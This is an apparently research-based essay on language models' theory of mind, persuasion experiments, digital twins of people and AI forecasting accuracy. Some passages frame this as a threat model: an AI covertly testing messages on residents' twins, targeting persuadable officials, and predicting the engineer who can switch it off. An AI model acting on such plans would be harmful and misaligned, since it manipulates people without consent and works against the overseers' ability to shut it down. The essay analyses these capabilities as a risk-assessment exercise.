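Newer models pass the plain test easily. In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% to the container where she believed the object was. The older and smaller GPT-4o-mini gave that container only 12–35%, apparently because it estimated where the object could be instead of where she thought it was.

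To use a belief in a plan, though, a system must predict how the person will act on it and then choose its own action in response. Models can fail at either step. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested the first. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, identified characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have averaged 50%. When the researchers reminded the model of the character's mental state, its accuracy rose to 63.2%, which suggests that it often failed to use what it had already worked out. They tested only fairly small models, so the strongest ones may not have this gap.

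Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly in *Position* that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken because they test only whether a model can state what someone will do, not whether it can adapt its own behaviour to that person. They call the first ability *literal* theory of mind and the second *functional* theory of mind. We take for granted that a person who can predict an opponent's move will use the prediction, but we can't safely assume the same of a language model.

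In one example, LLaMA-2 70B Chat played a hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so perfect play would earn 1 point a round and random play would average 0. The model predicted the opponent's next move correctly 92% of the time, yet it earned 0.86 points a round less than perfect play. Playing the winning reply to each of its own predictions would have cut that shortfall to 0.12. The model is now very old, and an opponent that never adapts is the easiest kind to exploit. But the criticism of the benchmarks applies to newer models too, because a model can still score well by stating correct predictions without having to act on them.

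In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) made models act on what they inferred. Two language-model players, each with a profession, had to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. The list had one word for each player's profession, one loosely related to both, and one common word related to neither. Suppose a beekeeper knows that her partner is a sailor, while the sailor knows nothing about her. She should choose the sailor's word, because the sailor has no way to guess hers, and the sailor should expect her to.

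Gemini 3.1 Pro managed this almost every time, while most of the other thirteen models succeeded in about 20–30% of games. When neither player knew the other's profession, the sensible choice was the unrelated word. Most models chose the word for their own profession instead, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless prompted to consider what its partner knew. Gemini may have had an advantage, since the researchers had used it to write the scenarios. The instructions also told both players exactly who knew what, so neither had to find out anything about the other.

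### A game in which telling everything loses

Moore and colleagues designed a game to test whether a persuader can discover what someone thinks and then use it. The persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals on a subject such as AI policy. Each proposal affects three things, for example the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three things, and prefers the proposal with the highest total score across them.

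The researchers chose the numbers so that a persuader loses by revealing either none of the facts or all of them. In a game of this kind, built around their example, the target gives a proposal one point for each increase in safety, speed or trust and subtracts one for each decrease. The persuader wants proposal A. The target doesn't know four facts: A increases speed, C decreases safety, B increases speed, and B increases trust.

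| Proposal | Target's total at the start | After learning about A's speed and C's safety | After learning everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | **2** |
| C | **1** | 0 | 0 |

The target at first prefers C and would prefer B if it knew everything. It chooses A only if the persuader reveals the two facts in the middle column and says nothing about B. If the target disliked speed, the persuader would have to reveal different facts.

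A persuader who reveals facts at random will rarely win. Two of the nine facts help her, two ruin the plan, and five make no difference. If she makes n random draws, with repeats allowed, her chance of success is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The bracket is the chance of drawing both helpful facts from the remaining seven. The product is highest at six draws, at 7.5%.

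The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in the *revealed* condition, but had to find out by asking in the *hidden* condition. The target in the first experiment was a program called a rational bot. It answered questions truthfully, accepted every fact it was told and chose whichever proposal scored best, but it never volunteered information and rhetoric had no effect on it. If two proposals tied, it stayed with the one it had preferred earlier. The persuaders were 124 people and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The people together played about 200 games per condition, and so did o3.

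When the target's mental states were shown, o3 won 65% of its games and people won 22%. When they were hidden, o3 won only 6%, no better than chance, while people won 29%. People did moderately well in both conditions, but o3 did well only when it could see what the target thought.

The conversations suggest why. In the hidden condition, people asked an average of 6.1 questions about the bot's knowledge or values and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 and revealed 5.3. In one game, o3 spent three messages praising a proposal because it would speed up AI development and raise public trust before it asked whether the bot wanted either, and the bot disliked both. A person who won a game in the hidden condition began by asking the bot what it was choosing and what it liked.

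Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 shows no evidence of planning theory of mind and probably relies on association. They concede that other weaknesses could produce the same result, including poor planning over several steps and difficulty with such an uncooperative partner. The revealed condition suggests a narrower fault, because there o3 was about three times as good as people at working out which facts would change the bot's mind. It did badly at noticing that it lacked information and seeking out what was missing.

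### People are easier to move than the bot

In the second experiment, human targets replaced the bot. The researchers told them what to value and paid them a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the third, the targets kept their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

| Target | Condition | o3 won | Human persuaders won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
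| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |

o3 did better than human persuaders in every condition with human targets, though its lead in the hidden conditions was small enough to be due to chance. The results are also less precise than those with the bot. The researchers discarded about half of the completed games in the second experiment and 61% in the third, because the target's first choice didn't match the values on record. The 94% rests on just 18 games.

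o3 hadn't started to investigate its targets more carefully. In the hidden condition with assigned values, it asked an average of 0.4 questions per game. Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen if it had heard the same facts as the human targets, and found that o3 would have won 2% of those games instead of 51%. Human persuaders would also have won 2%, instead of 34%, so they too had mostly stopped doing what worked on the bot.

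This is partly because people are more cooperative than the bot. They volunteered what they wanted, for instance by asking which option was best for the environment. When two proposals suited them equally, they could choose the one the persuader preferred as a favour. Persuaders could also try to change the target's values, as o3 apparently tried to do in one conversation by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

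The targets weren't simply making mistakes. In the experiment with assigned values, their choices never served those values worse than the bot's would have, and in 19% of games they served them better. Some games had a proposal that was better for both sides than the target's first choice, and people found it more often than the bot did. A persuader can therefore win without tricking anyone, and without an accurate picture of the target's mind. (Larger persuasion trials also show that language models can change people's opinions, but they don't isolate how.)

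### Creating beliefs by moving people and things

The game with the rational bot doesn't show whether models newer than o3 have caught up. The closest later evidence comes from *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026). It places the model in the Sally story and asks it to give Sally a false belief through its actions, rather than to say where she will look.

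One goal is for Olivia to believe that a laptop is in the break room while she is in the cafeteria and the laptop is in reception. The solution is to take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception while she can't see it. Harder tasks combine up to three such goals or involve beliefs about beliefs, such as making Liam think that Olivia thinks the laptop is in reception. Slater and colleagues gave 600 tasks to six models, and 40 people attempted the same tasks between them.

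On the 440 tasks that required a false belief, GPT-5 succeeded 80% of the time and people 55%. The rate was 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two older Claude Haiku models almost never succeeded. On tasks that involved only true beliefs, GPT-5 and people did about equally well.

The human figure is only a rough benchmark. The participants were online workers who had passed two practice tasks, and they used a click-and-drag display because people in a pilot had done badly with text. GPT-5's success also varied more than theirs between settings such as a hotel and a military base, so it may have relied more on the wording.

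The researchers also turned each task into a story with questions about who believed what, which tests Riemer and colleagues' complaint directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the questions correctly for 84% of the false-belief tasks but could bring about those beliefs in only 34%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 81% and 48%. GPT-5 scored 77% on the questions and 80% on the actions, so in this setting it acted about as well as it answered. It completed 74 tasks despite getting at least one question about them wrong. The questions alone would have badly overstated what the middle group of models could do, and would have been a poor guide to which tasks GPT-5 would fail.

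So newer models narrow the gap between describing a belief and planning with it. But neither this study nor the word-matching game tests what o3 failed to do, which was to find out something that another player knew and it didn't. The characters in this study want nothing, go wherever the model sends them and believe exactly what they have seen. GPT-5 could therefore work out everyone's beliefs from the rules and its own record of events, much as o3 could read the bot's values off the screen in the revealed condition. We can't tell from either study whether a newer model would do better than 6% against the rational bot.

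### What a planner loses by relying on association

A strategic AI might not need a causal model of people's minds to predict them. Riemer and colleagues note that a forecaster can predict someone perfectly from a variable that correlates with the one the person is considering. They argue that if the forecasts are right, it makes no practical difference whether a theory of mind produced them. This seems correct for a system that only watches.

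But a planner interferes with what it watches, which can break the association it relies on, as the forecaster did by secretly refilling Maria's coffee jar. An AI might know from thousands of cases that officials who receive a favourable legal opinion on a contract usually sign it. They may sign because they trust the lawyer, in which case an opinion from a stranger won't help. Or they may commission an opinion only after deciding to sign, and then even one from the right lawyer won't persuade an undecided official. The AI can't tell which explanation is right by counting signatures, and each requires a different plan.

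Relying on association also makes it harder to know what to ask. The four rows in Maria's table show that finding out whether she has looked in the jar would settle the matter. A forecaster who knows only that people with her habits often go to the café has no reason to prefer that question to any other. o3 behaved somewhat like this forecaster against the bot, revealing many facts whether or not it had information about the bot's preferences.

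Matching past cases also works poorly in rare situations. Cuzzolin argues that theory of mind helps most with these, because people's beliefs and desires could lead to far more kinds of behaviour than anyone has seen. If a minister has never faced a bank run during an election, there are no past cases to match, but someone who knows what she fears and whom she believes can still make a reasoned guess. However, Cuzzolin also notes that people learn their theories of other minds from observation, so it isn't obvious how those theories can predict behaviour no one has observed.

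These losses may matter little in ordinary conversation, because people tell each other what they want, and o3 persuaded about half of its human targets while asking them almost nothing. The losses matter more with someone who answers only what she is asked and ignores attempts to persuade her. The rational bot did only that and never lied, yet it defeated o3 in 94% of the hidden games. An observer who discovered this weakness could exploit it, so o3 would not have looked omniscient to her. But developers could probably train a model to ask before arguing, so it would be risky to count on later models having the same weakness.

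## Simulating individuals and populations

An AI that cannot question someone may be able to question their *digital twin*, a model built from one person's data and meant to answer new questions as that person would. Most current twins are ordinary language models. A developer puts the person's interview or survey answers into the prompt, tells the model to reply as that person, and asks the new question. An AI could test hundreds of messages on the twins of a whole town, without the residents' knowledge, before sending one to a real resident.

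### The right average and the wrong people

Suppose five committee members rate a plan to close a power station, from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour), and three models forecast their ratings.

| Member | Real rating | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Chloe | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Dev | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Eve | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
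| **Average** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Exact matches** | | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Model A predicts the typical answer for everyone, so it gets the average right but shows no disagreement. Model B gets the whole distribution right (one 2, three 3s and one 4) but swaps the opponent and the supporter, so a lobbyist who trusted it would waste her time on Eve. Model C gets every rating wrong but puts all five people in the right order. If the lobbyist learns from earlier votes that its forecasts are one point too low, she can add a point to each and predict every rating correctly.

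Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that shuffling simulated answers among the people does not change the averages or distributions. They rebuilt twelve behavioural studies with digital twins and found that the twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about which individuals differed from the average.

### A thousand interviews

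*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known twins. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for two hours about their lives and opinions, and a language model received the full transcript as its prompt. The people and their twins then took the same tests, including 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The people retook the tests two weeks later.

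The twins chose the same survey answer as their human counterparts 68.85% of the time. The people repeated their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. *Normalised accuracy* divides the twins' rate by the people's rate:

0.6885 / 0.8125 = 0.85.

Dividing in this way allows for answers that people change from one fortnight to the next, which no twin could be expected to match.

Random guessing would match 27% of the answers, which is already a normalised accuracy of 0.33, so a score of 0.85 is not 85% of the way from ignorance to a perfect forecast. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71, so the interview added 0.14.

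A twin can also score above 1. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time. Her answers on two occasions would match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A twin that always gave her usual answer would match her 90% of the time and score 0.90/0.82 = 1.10.

When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview transcript, normalised accuracy fell only to 0.79, so a small part of the interview provided much of the benefit. The abstract of a revised version of the study gives 83% for interviews alone, 82% for survey answers alone, 86% for both and 74% for demographics. An existing survey can therefore be nearly as useful as a two-hour interview.

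The twins predicted behaviour less well when money was at stake. In games where people decided how much to share or whether to trust a stranger, the twins' normalised correlation was 0.66. Their average error in these games was also not detectably smaller than that of twins given only demographic data.

### The typical answer

Normalised accuracy also doesn't show how often people agree with one another. If nine people in ten give the same answer to a question, twins that all give that answer will look like good copies of most of them. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested how much this matters in four public datasets. It compared the twins with a forecaster that ignores the person and always predicts the *item mean*, the average of other people's answers to the same question.

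The item mean, which is the average answer to each question, predicted people's answers better than the language model did in all four comparisons. One of these used Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. There, the item mean was 92.6% as accurate as people's own earlier answers, and the language model's simulated "twins" of those people were 89.0% as accurate.

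The comparison slightly favors the item mean, because that mean uses other people's answers to the same question being forecast. An AI wouldn't have those answers for a question nobody had yet asked. Ahn and colleagues also didn't rescore Park's interview-based twins. But the result shows that a twin can score close to 0.9 without containing any information specific to the person it models.

To measure what is particular to a person, Ahn and colleagues split each answer into four parts:

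answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise.

Suppose people on average give a proposed bridge toll 40 points out of 100. Ana tends to rate any proposal 5 points higher than others do, which is her person signal. But she drives across that bridge every morning, so she rates this proposal 25 points lower than her general habits would suggest, and that gap is her person-by-item signal. If a good mood adds 3 points that day, her answer is 40 + 5 − 25 + 3 = 23.

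People in Twin-2K-500 had answered some questions twice, a median of about four weeks apart, so the researchers could separate lasting differences from noise. After subtracting the item means, they attributed 6.4% of the remaining variation to the person signal (lasting differences between people across all items), 54.8% to the person-by-item signal (lasting differences specific to particular items) and 38.8% to noise. The twins recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. A person's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, so most of what the twins missed was predictable.

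The twins' errors come partly from a poor model, not only from missing data. In another of the datasets, the twins' forecasts explained 4.4% of the variation around the item means, while a simple regression on the same personal records explained 9.0%. The regression could learn from how other people had answered the question, which the twins couldn't, but its score shows that the records contained more information about individuals than the language model extracted. Twins based on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than those based on the older GPT-4.1.

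Someone who compared such twins only with survey averages might find few errors, but any participant could find many by reading her own twin's answers about her.

### When personal data help

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how much a twin improves when given more data about its person. Tianyi Peng and colleagues used twins of the Twin-2K-500 participants to forecast 164 outcomes in new studies. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) report in *Synthetic Personalities* that twins with the full record scored 74.8% for accuracy, twins with 14 demographic facts 74.6%, and twins with no personal data 73.4%. The correlation between twins' and people's answers to a given question averaged only about 0.2.

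Kinzinger and Hartmann's own twins did considerably better. They took 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that began in 1984, and put up to 766 of each person's answers into the prompt. The twins then answered 183 questions the researchers had held back. One model scored about 65% with no personal data and 76% with all of it, and the best twins reached 78.8%. The highest average correlation was 0.59.

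The most likely reason for the gap is that the researchers chose the held-back questions at random from the same survey. A twin given a man's job, rent and country of birth can infer a lot about his other answers on work, housing and migration. Many of Peng's outcomes had no such connection to the person's record. The item-mean study shows the same pattern. The person-by-item signal that the twins recovered made up 13.4 percentage points of the variation on ten questions about support for policies and 0.4 points on 29 questions about other matters.

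A strategic AI may also have to rely on information that people have already left behind, because a hostile official won't agree to an interview. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models people's Facebook posts and asked the models to answer a 60-question personality test as each person would. The posts did not consistently improve the answers. The models were most accurate for people near the middle of each trait. For people at the extremes, they often predicted scores near the middle or were accurate at only one end of the trait.

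When the researchers replaced the posts with a person's actual trait scores, GPT-4 gave fairly consistent answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. So it could simulate a personality described to it but was poor at inferring one from posts. Adding more posts didn't steadily help. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, two of the models tested, are now old, and newer models may infer personality better. But someone planning around opponents will care most about unusual people, whom these twins simulated worst.

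### Models trained on human choices

Researchers have also tried changing the model instead of the prompt. Marcel Binz and colleagues trained Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1, on ten million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann's summary, Centaur became better at predicting people who were not in its training data and also generalized to new tasks.

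Critics doubt that Centaur works as people do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported in 2025 that it could recall a string of 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. A model can predict human choices in the kinds of experiment it has seen and still behave unlike any human in a slightly different one. In follow-up work, Binz and colleagues found that the extra training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant makes it less like people. Telling an assistant to adopt a persona didn't improve its forecasts of individuals.

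Akaash Kolluri and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models on 2.9 million responses from 210 social-science experiments. On studies excluded from training, the models' answers matched the distribution of human answers 12–13% better than GPT-4o's did.

Ahn and colleagues re-evaluated one of these models on how well it predicts individuals. After ordinary training on human answers, its predictions explained 7.6% of the variation in people's answers around each item's mean in the studies it was trained on, but only 0.7% in new studies. With a second training method, the figures were 3.7% and 1.8%. GPT-4o-mini, without this training, also explained 1.8% in the new studies. The training therefore seems to have improved the model's predictions about groups, but not to have added much to its predictions about individuals in new studies.

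### Inflated effects and sensible twins

An AI choosing between two messages has to predict how much each will change people's responses. Park and colleagues tested the twins on five published experiments. The human participants and the twins reproduced the same four of the original findings, but the twins reacted far more strongly than people did. In one study, the difference between conditions was 0.33 standard deviations for people and 2.97 for the twins.

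Twins that are too much alike may explain part of this. If a message raises support by 10 points, the effect is half a standard deviation when people's opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, but a full standard deviation when the twins' opinions have one of only 10. Wang and colleagues note that larger studies also find that language models recover some effects and their directions but can distort their sizes. Models have even more trouble with interactions, where an effect depends on the person or the setting.

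Twins also show fewer biases in judgement than the people they model. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested twins for 16 well-known effects, mostly biases in judgement, that the people in Twin-2K-500 had shown. Depending on the model, the twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of them.

One test of bias checks whether people who have just been given a number guess closer to it when asked how many African countries there are. Twins based on the model Qwen 2.5 Max answered 54, the correct figure, 99.95% of the time. When asked about a risky vaccine, about 45% of people typically refuse it, because harm from acting feels worse to them than harm from doing nothing. In the five models for which Zhang and Ma report a rate, 0.2% to 9.4% of twins refused. A health ministry that planned a campaign using such twins would expect little resistance.

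Peng and colleagues compare twins to funhouse mirrors and list five distortions. Twins are too alike, and on 154 of the 164 outcomes they varied less than the people they stood for. They also rely on demographic stereotypes, represent some groups less accurately than others, drift in their political views, and are too rational.

### Simulated populations

These faults matter less if the planner only wants to know what a large group thinks. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system that runs on a laptop and needs no interviews. It got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. (An answer that predicted no difference counted as half right, so a system that never predicted one would score 50%.)

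On new questions from survey families it had already seen, the specialised system's forecast distributions were off by about 4.5 percentage points, meaning that 4.5% of respondents would have to change their answers for the forecast to match reality. Using the national figures for every group was off by 5.6 points. The gain is useful, but the national figures alone already provided most of the accuracy. On another set of new questions, Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model shown a few examples, was more accurate than the specialised system.

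New questions test a simulation better than old ones, because a model can often recall or infer the result of an old poll. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that a simulated panel came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The report was published by Verasight, a polling firm with a commercial interest in the answer, but the gap between these errors fits other evidence that digital twins reproduce typical answers.

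A bigger panel didn't solve the problem. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error from 6.8 points to 6.7. If b is the error that all the simulated people share and s is the spread of their separate errors, the average of n of them has an expected squared error of

b² + s²/n.

Increasing the number of people tenfold cuts the last term by 90% but leaves b unchanged. Pollsters can improve accuracy with larger samples because their respondents are separate people, but five thousand twins that run on one language model share its mistakes.

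### Learning from inaccurate twins

Digital twins can get people's answers wrong and still reproduce how answers to different questions are related. *SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses those relationships to correct the twins' answers. It needs real people's answers to some earlier questions, called reference questions, and their twins' answers to both those questions and a new one.

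Suppose the twins rate every film one star too high, but each twin's rating of a new thriller is close to the average of its ratings of two older ones. The method learns that rule from the twins and applies it to the people's own ratings. If a viewer gave the older thrillers 2 and 3 stars, the method forecasts 2.5 for the new one, regardless of how her twin rated it.

In symbols, let T be the table of the n twins' answers to the reference questions and t their answers to the new one. One version of the method finds the weights β that minimise

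‖Tβ − t‖²/n + λ‖β‖²,

where the λ term keeps the weights small so that the rule doesn't fit accidents in the data. If H is the table of the people's real reference answers, their forecast answers to the new question are Hβ. No real person's answer to the new question enters the calculation.

Fan and colleagues tried this on 500 users of MovieLens, a film-rating site. The raw twins' ratings had an average correlation of 0.35 with the users' real ratings. Adding the users' ratings of other films to the prompt raised it to 0.41, and learning the rule from the twins raised it to 0.52. Both methods used the same ratings, so the gain from 0.41 to 0.52 came from using them better.

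The method also improved all thirteen kinds of twin the researchers tested on Twin-2K-500. The worst, which had extra training on survey answers, rose from 0.06 to 0.30 and became the best. A related version needs only the overall results of earlier questions. It gives some twins more weight so that the simulated crowd matches those results, and it cut the error in forecast distributions by 46–57%.

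The repair works only where answers correlate with one another among twins as they do among people. It also needs many real answers from each person. Each film forecast drew on a user's ratings of up to 249 other films, and few generals or ministers leave a record like that. Even after the repair, a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variance between people.

### Simulated experts in a crisis

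A government's decision depends on how its members argue with one another as well as on what each one thinks. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national-security experts with language models in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts played in teams, and models such as GPT-4 simulated the teams' decisions.

The models' choices matched the experts' on the broad course of the crisis but differed on particular actions, and they could be more aggressive. They also changed with how the researchers ran the simulation, such as whether a model decided for the team directly or first wrote out a discussion among the players. These discussions were implausibly harmonious, and describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

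That insensitivity is a serious fault in a forecast of a small group. If the committee in the table must be unanimous to close the power station, Ana's objection would block the closure, but Model A shows nobody objecting. The models in the wargame are now well behind the best, and a newer one could surely write a more convincing disagreement, but a planner would need it to show which of the real experts would object, and to what.

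### What a planner can do with averages

Many plans require predicting only the average response. An AI trying to sell a product or win a referendum can test messages on simulated people and use the best one without ever learning who responded. It mainly has to rank the messages correctly, so a simulation that exaggerates their effects does little harm as long as it exaggerates them all equally.

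Averages are a poor guide to how many people will fiercely oppose a plan. Suppose hostility to a reform follows a bell curve in a population of a million, with an average of 50 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. About 23,000 people then score above 90. In one of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, the twins' answers typically had 63% of the human spread. A simulation with the right average but a spread reduced by that much, to a standard deviation of 12.6, would show only about 750 people above 90. If those are the people who strike, sue or leak documents, a planner relying on the simulation would underestimate their number by a factor of 30.

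Weak forecasts of individuals can still be valuable when the AI may choose its target. Suppose it wants the most persuadable of 100 officials and its forecasts have a correlation of 0.2 with the truth. The official it ranks highest will on average be half a standard deviation more persuadable than the typical one. (Perfect forecasts would find someone 2.5 standard deviations above.)

The AI can't choose its target when its plan depends on one particular person, such as the engineer who can switch it off. With a correlation of 0.2, its typical error in forecasting her would be 98% as large (√(1 − 0.2²)) as the error of someone who knew only the average engineer. Even with the 0.59 correlation from the German panel, the error would be 81% as large.

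## Forecasting events and the effects of one's own actions

A digital twin forecasts how one person would answer a question. Many plans depend instead on public events, such as whether a parliament passes a bill by the end of June. AI systems now forecast such events almost as well as the best humans. The usual human standard is the *superforecaster*, a person with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts of world events.

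### How a forecasting system works

Most AI forecasters are general-purpose language models inside a *scaffold*, a program that leads the model through a long research process (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a loop. The system starts with a question and the information available at the time. It takes an action, such as a web search, adds the result to its notes, and repeats this until it gives a probability. A model that answers immediately goes through the loop once.

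For the question about the bill, a full system might work like this:

1. It splits the question into smaller ones, such as whether the government has the votes and whether the calendar leaves time for a final reading.
2. It writes search queries for each one, collects news and official documents, and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date.
3. It looks for a base rate. If 12 of 40 similar bills passed in the same amount of time, it starts from 30%.
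4. It adjusts for what is different this time. A small party has just promised its votes, so the estimate rises to 45%.
5. Several models, or several runs of one model, repeat the work separately. Suppose they give 41%, 44%, 45%, 52% and 97%, the last because one run mistook a committee vote for the final one.
6. It combines the answers. The median is 45%, while the average would be 56% because of that one mistake.
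7. It recalibrates the result, using its record on earlier questions.

A common way to recalibrate is to turn the forecast p into a new forecast p′ by the rule

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b ln(p/(1 − p)),

where the developer chooses a and b to fit past outcomes. The cautious forecaster of the judge's rulings said 0.8 and 0.2 when the true frequencies were 0.9 and 0.1. Setting a to 0 and b to about 1.58 repairs both forecasts. An overconfident forecaster needs a b below 1, which pulls every forecast towards 50%.

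Real systems vary in how many of these steps they use. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs simple bots that search the news, answer a prompt of about thirty lines five times, and combine the answers. The prompt instructs the model to describe how each outcome could happen, and includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for most questions, as 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the site's spring 2026 tournament resolved as "no". The system built by Cassi, a British startup, also generates sub-questions and uses several models, with another model examining their reasoning and giving the final forecast.

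Models seem to need search to forecast events well. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave models questions from the prediction market Polymarket without access to news. Four Claude models got Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, where lower is better, against 0.216 for a forecaster who gave the base rate every time. Newer versions did no better than older ones, even though some of the questions had resolved before the newest models' training data ended, which should have helped those models.

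Extra reasoning also helps once a model can search. Metaculus ran eight models with and without additional reasoning, and all eight scored higher with it. Scaffolds have also begun to matter. Metaculus's best simple bot ranked second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

Much of AI's advantage over human forecasters comes from speed and breadth. A forecaster who works with the startup Preseen writes in his newsletter, Telling the Future, that its system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. The weaknesses he lists include web pages the system can't open, misapplied probability and overconfidence in its own reasoning.

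### Parity with superforecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), is the main benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are *market questions* from prediction markets and forecasting sites. FRI considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because they often require judgement about one-off events, whereas dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data.

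In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July 17 AI entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only those questions. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

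FRI tested each leading system against the assumption that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These results can't prove equality, because a small or noisy sample can also produce high p-values. FRI interprets them as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

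The human side of the comparison is old. According to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts on 21 July 2024 and have made none since. The AI systems answered later questions, so FRI has to adjust for difficulty. On market questions it does this by subtracting the market's own squared error:

adjusted score = (p − Y)² − (m − Y)²,

where p is the forecast, m is the market price on the day forecasts are due, and Y is the outcome. A negative average means the forecaster beat the market. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, which gives −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score, on different questions, was −0.0220.

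The comparison is fair only if the market was equally hard to beat on both sets of questions. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had received an easier mix of close and one-sided questions, and found that correcting for the mix barely changed their score. This doesn't show whether markets in general became harder to beat between 2024 and 2026. FRI announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would largely remove the problem, but it does not appear to have published results yet.

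Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer, replied within days with *Not So Fast*. The article objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally do best in teams that discuss and revise. It also objects that some "market" questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be answered with just a sports database. An earlier Good Judgment article, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, reports a survey respondent's worry that, with new AI entries every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human score by luck.

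### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus's own contests answer the complaints about old forecasts and isolated forecasters. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site, answer a sample of the bots' questions while the outcomes are still unknown. They can see one another's forecasts and discuss them. Metaculus takes the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, combines their forecasts, and compares the result with the professionals' combined forecast. If an event happens, the bots' score on that question is

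100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

so a negative score means that the professionals gave the true outcome a higher probability.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' typical probability for the true outcome, as a share of the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
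| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

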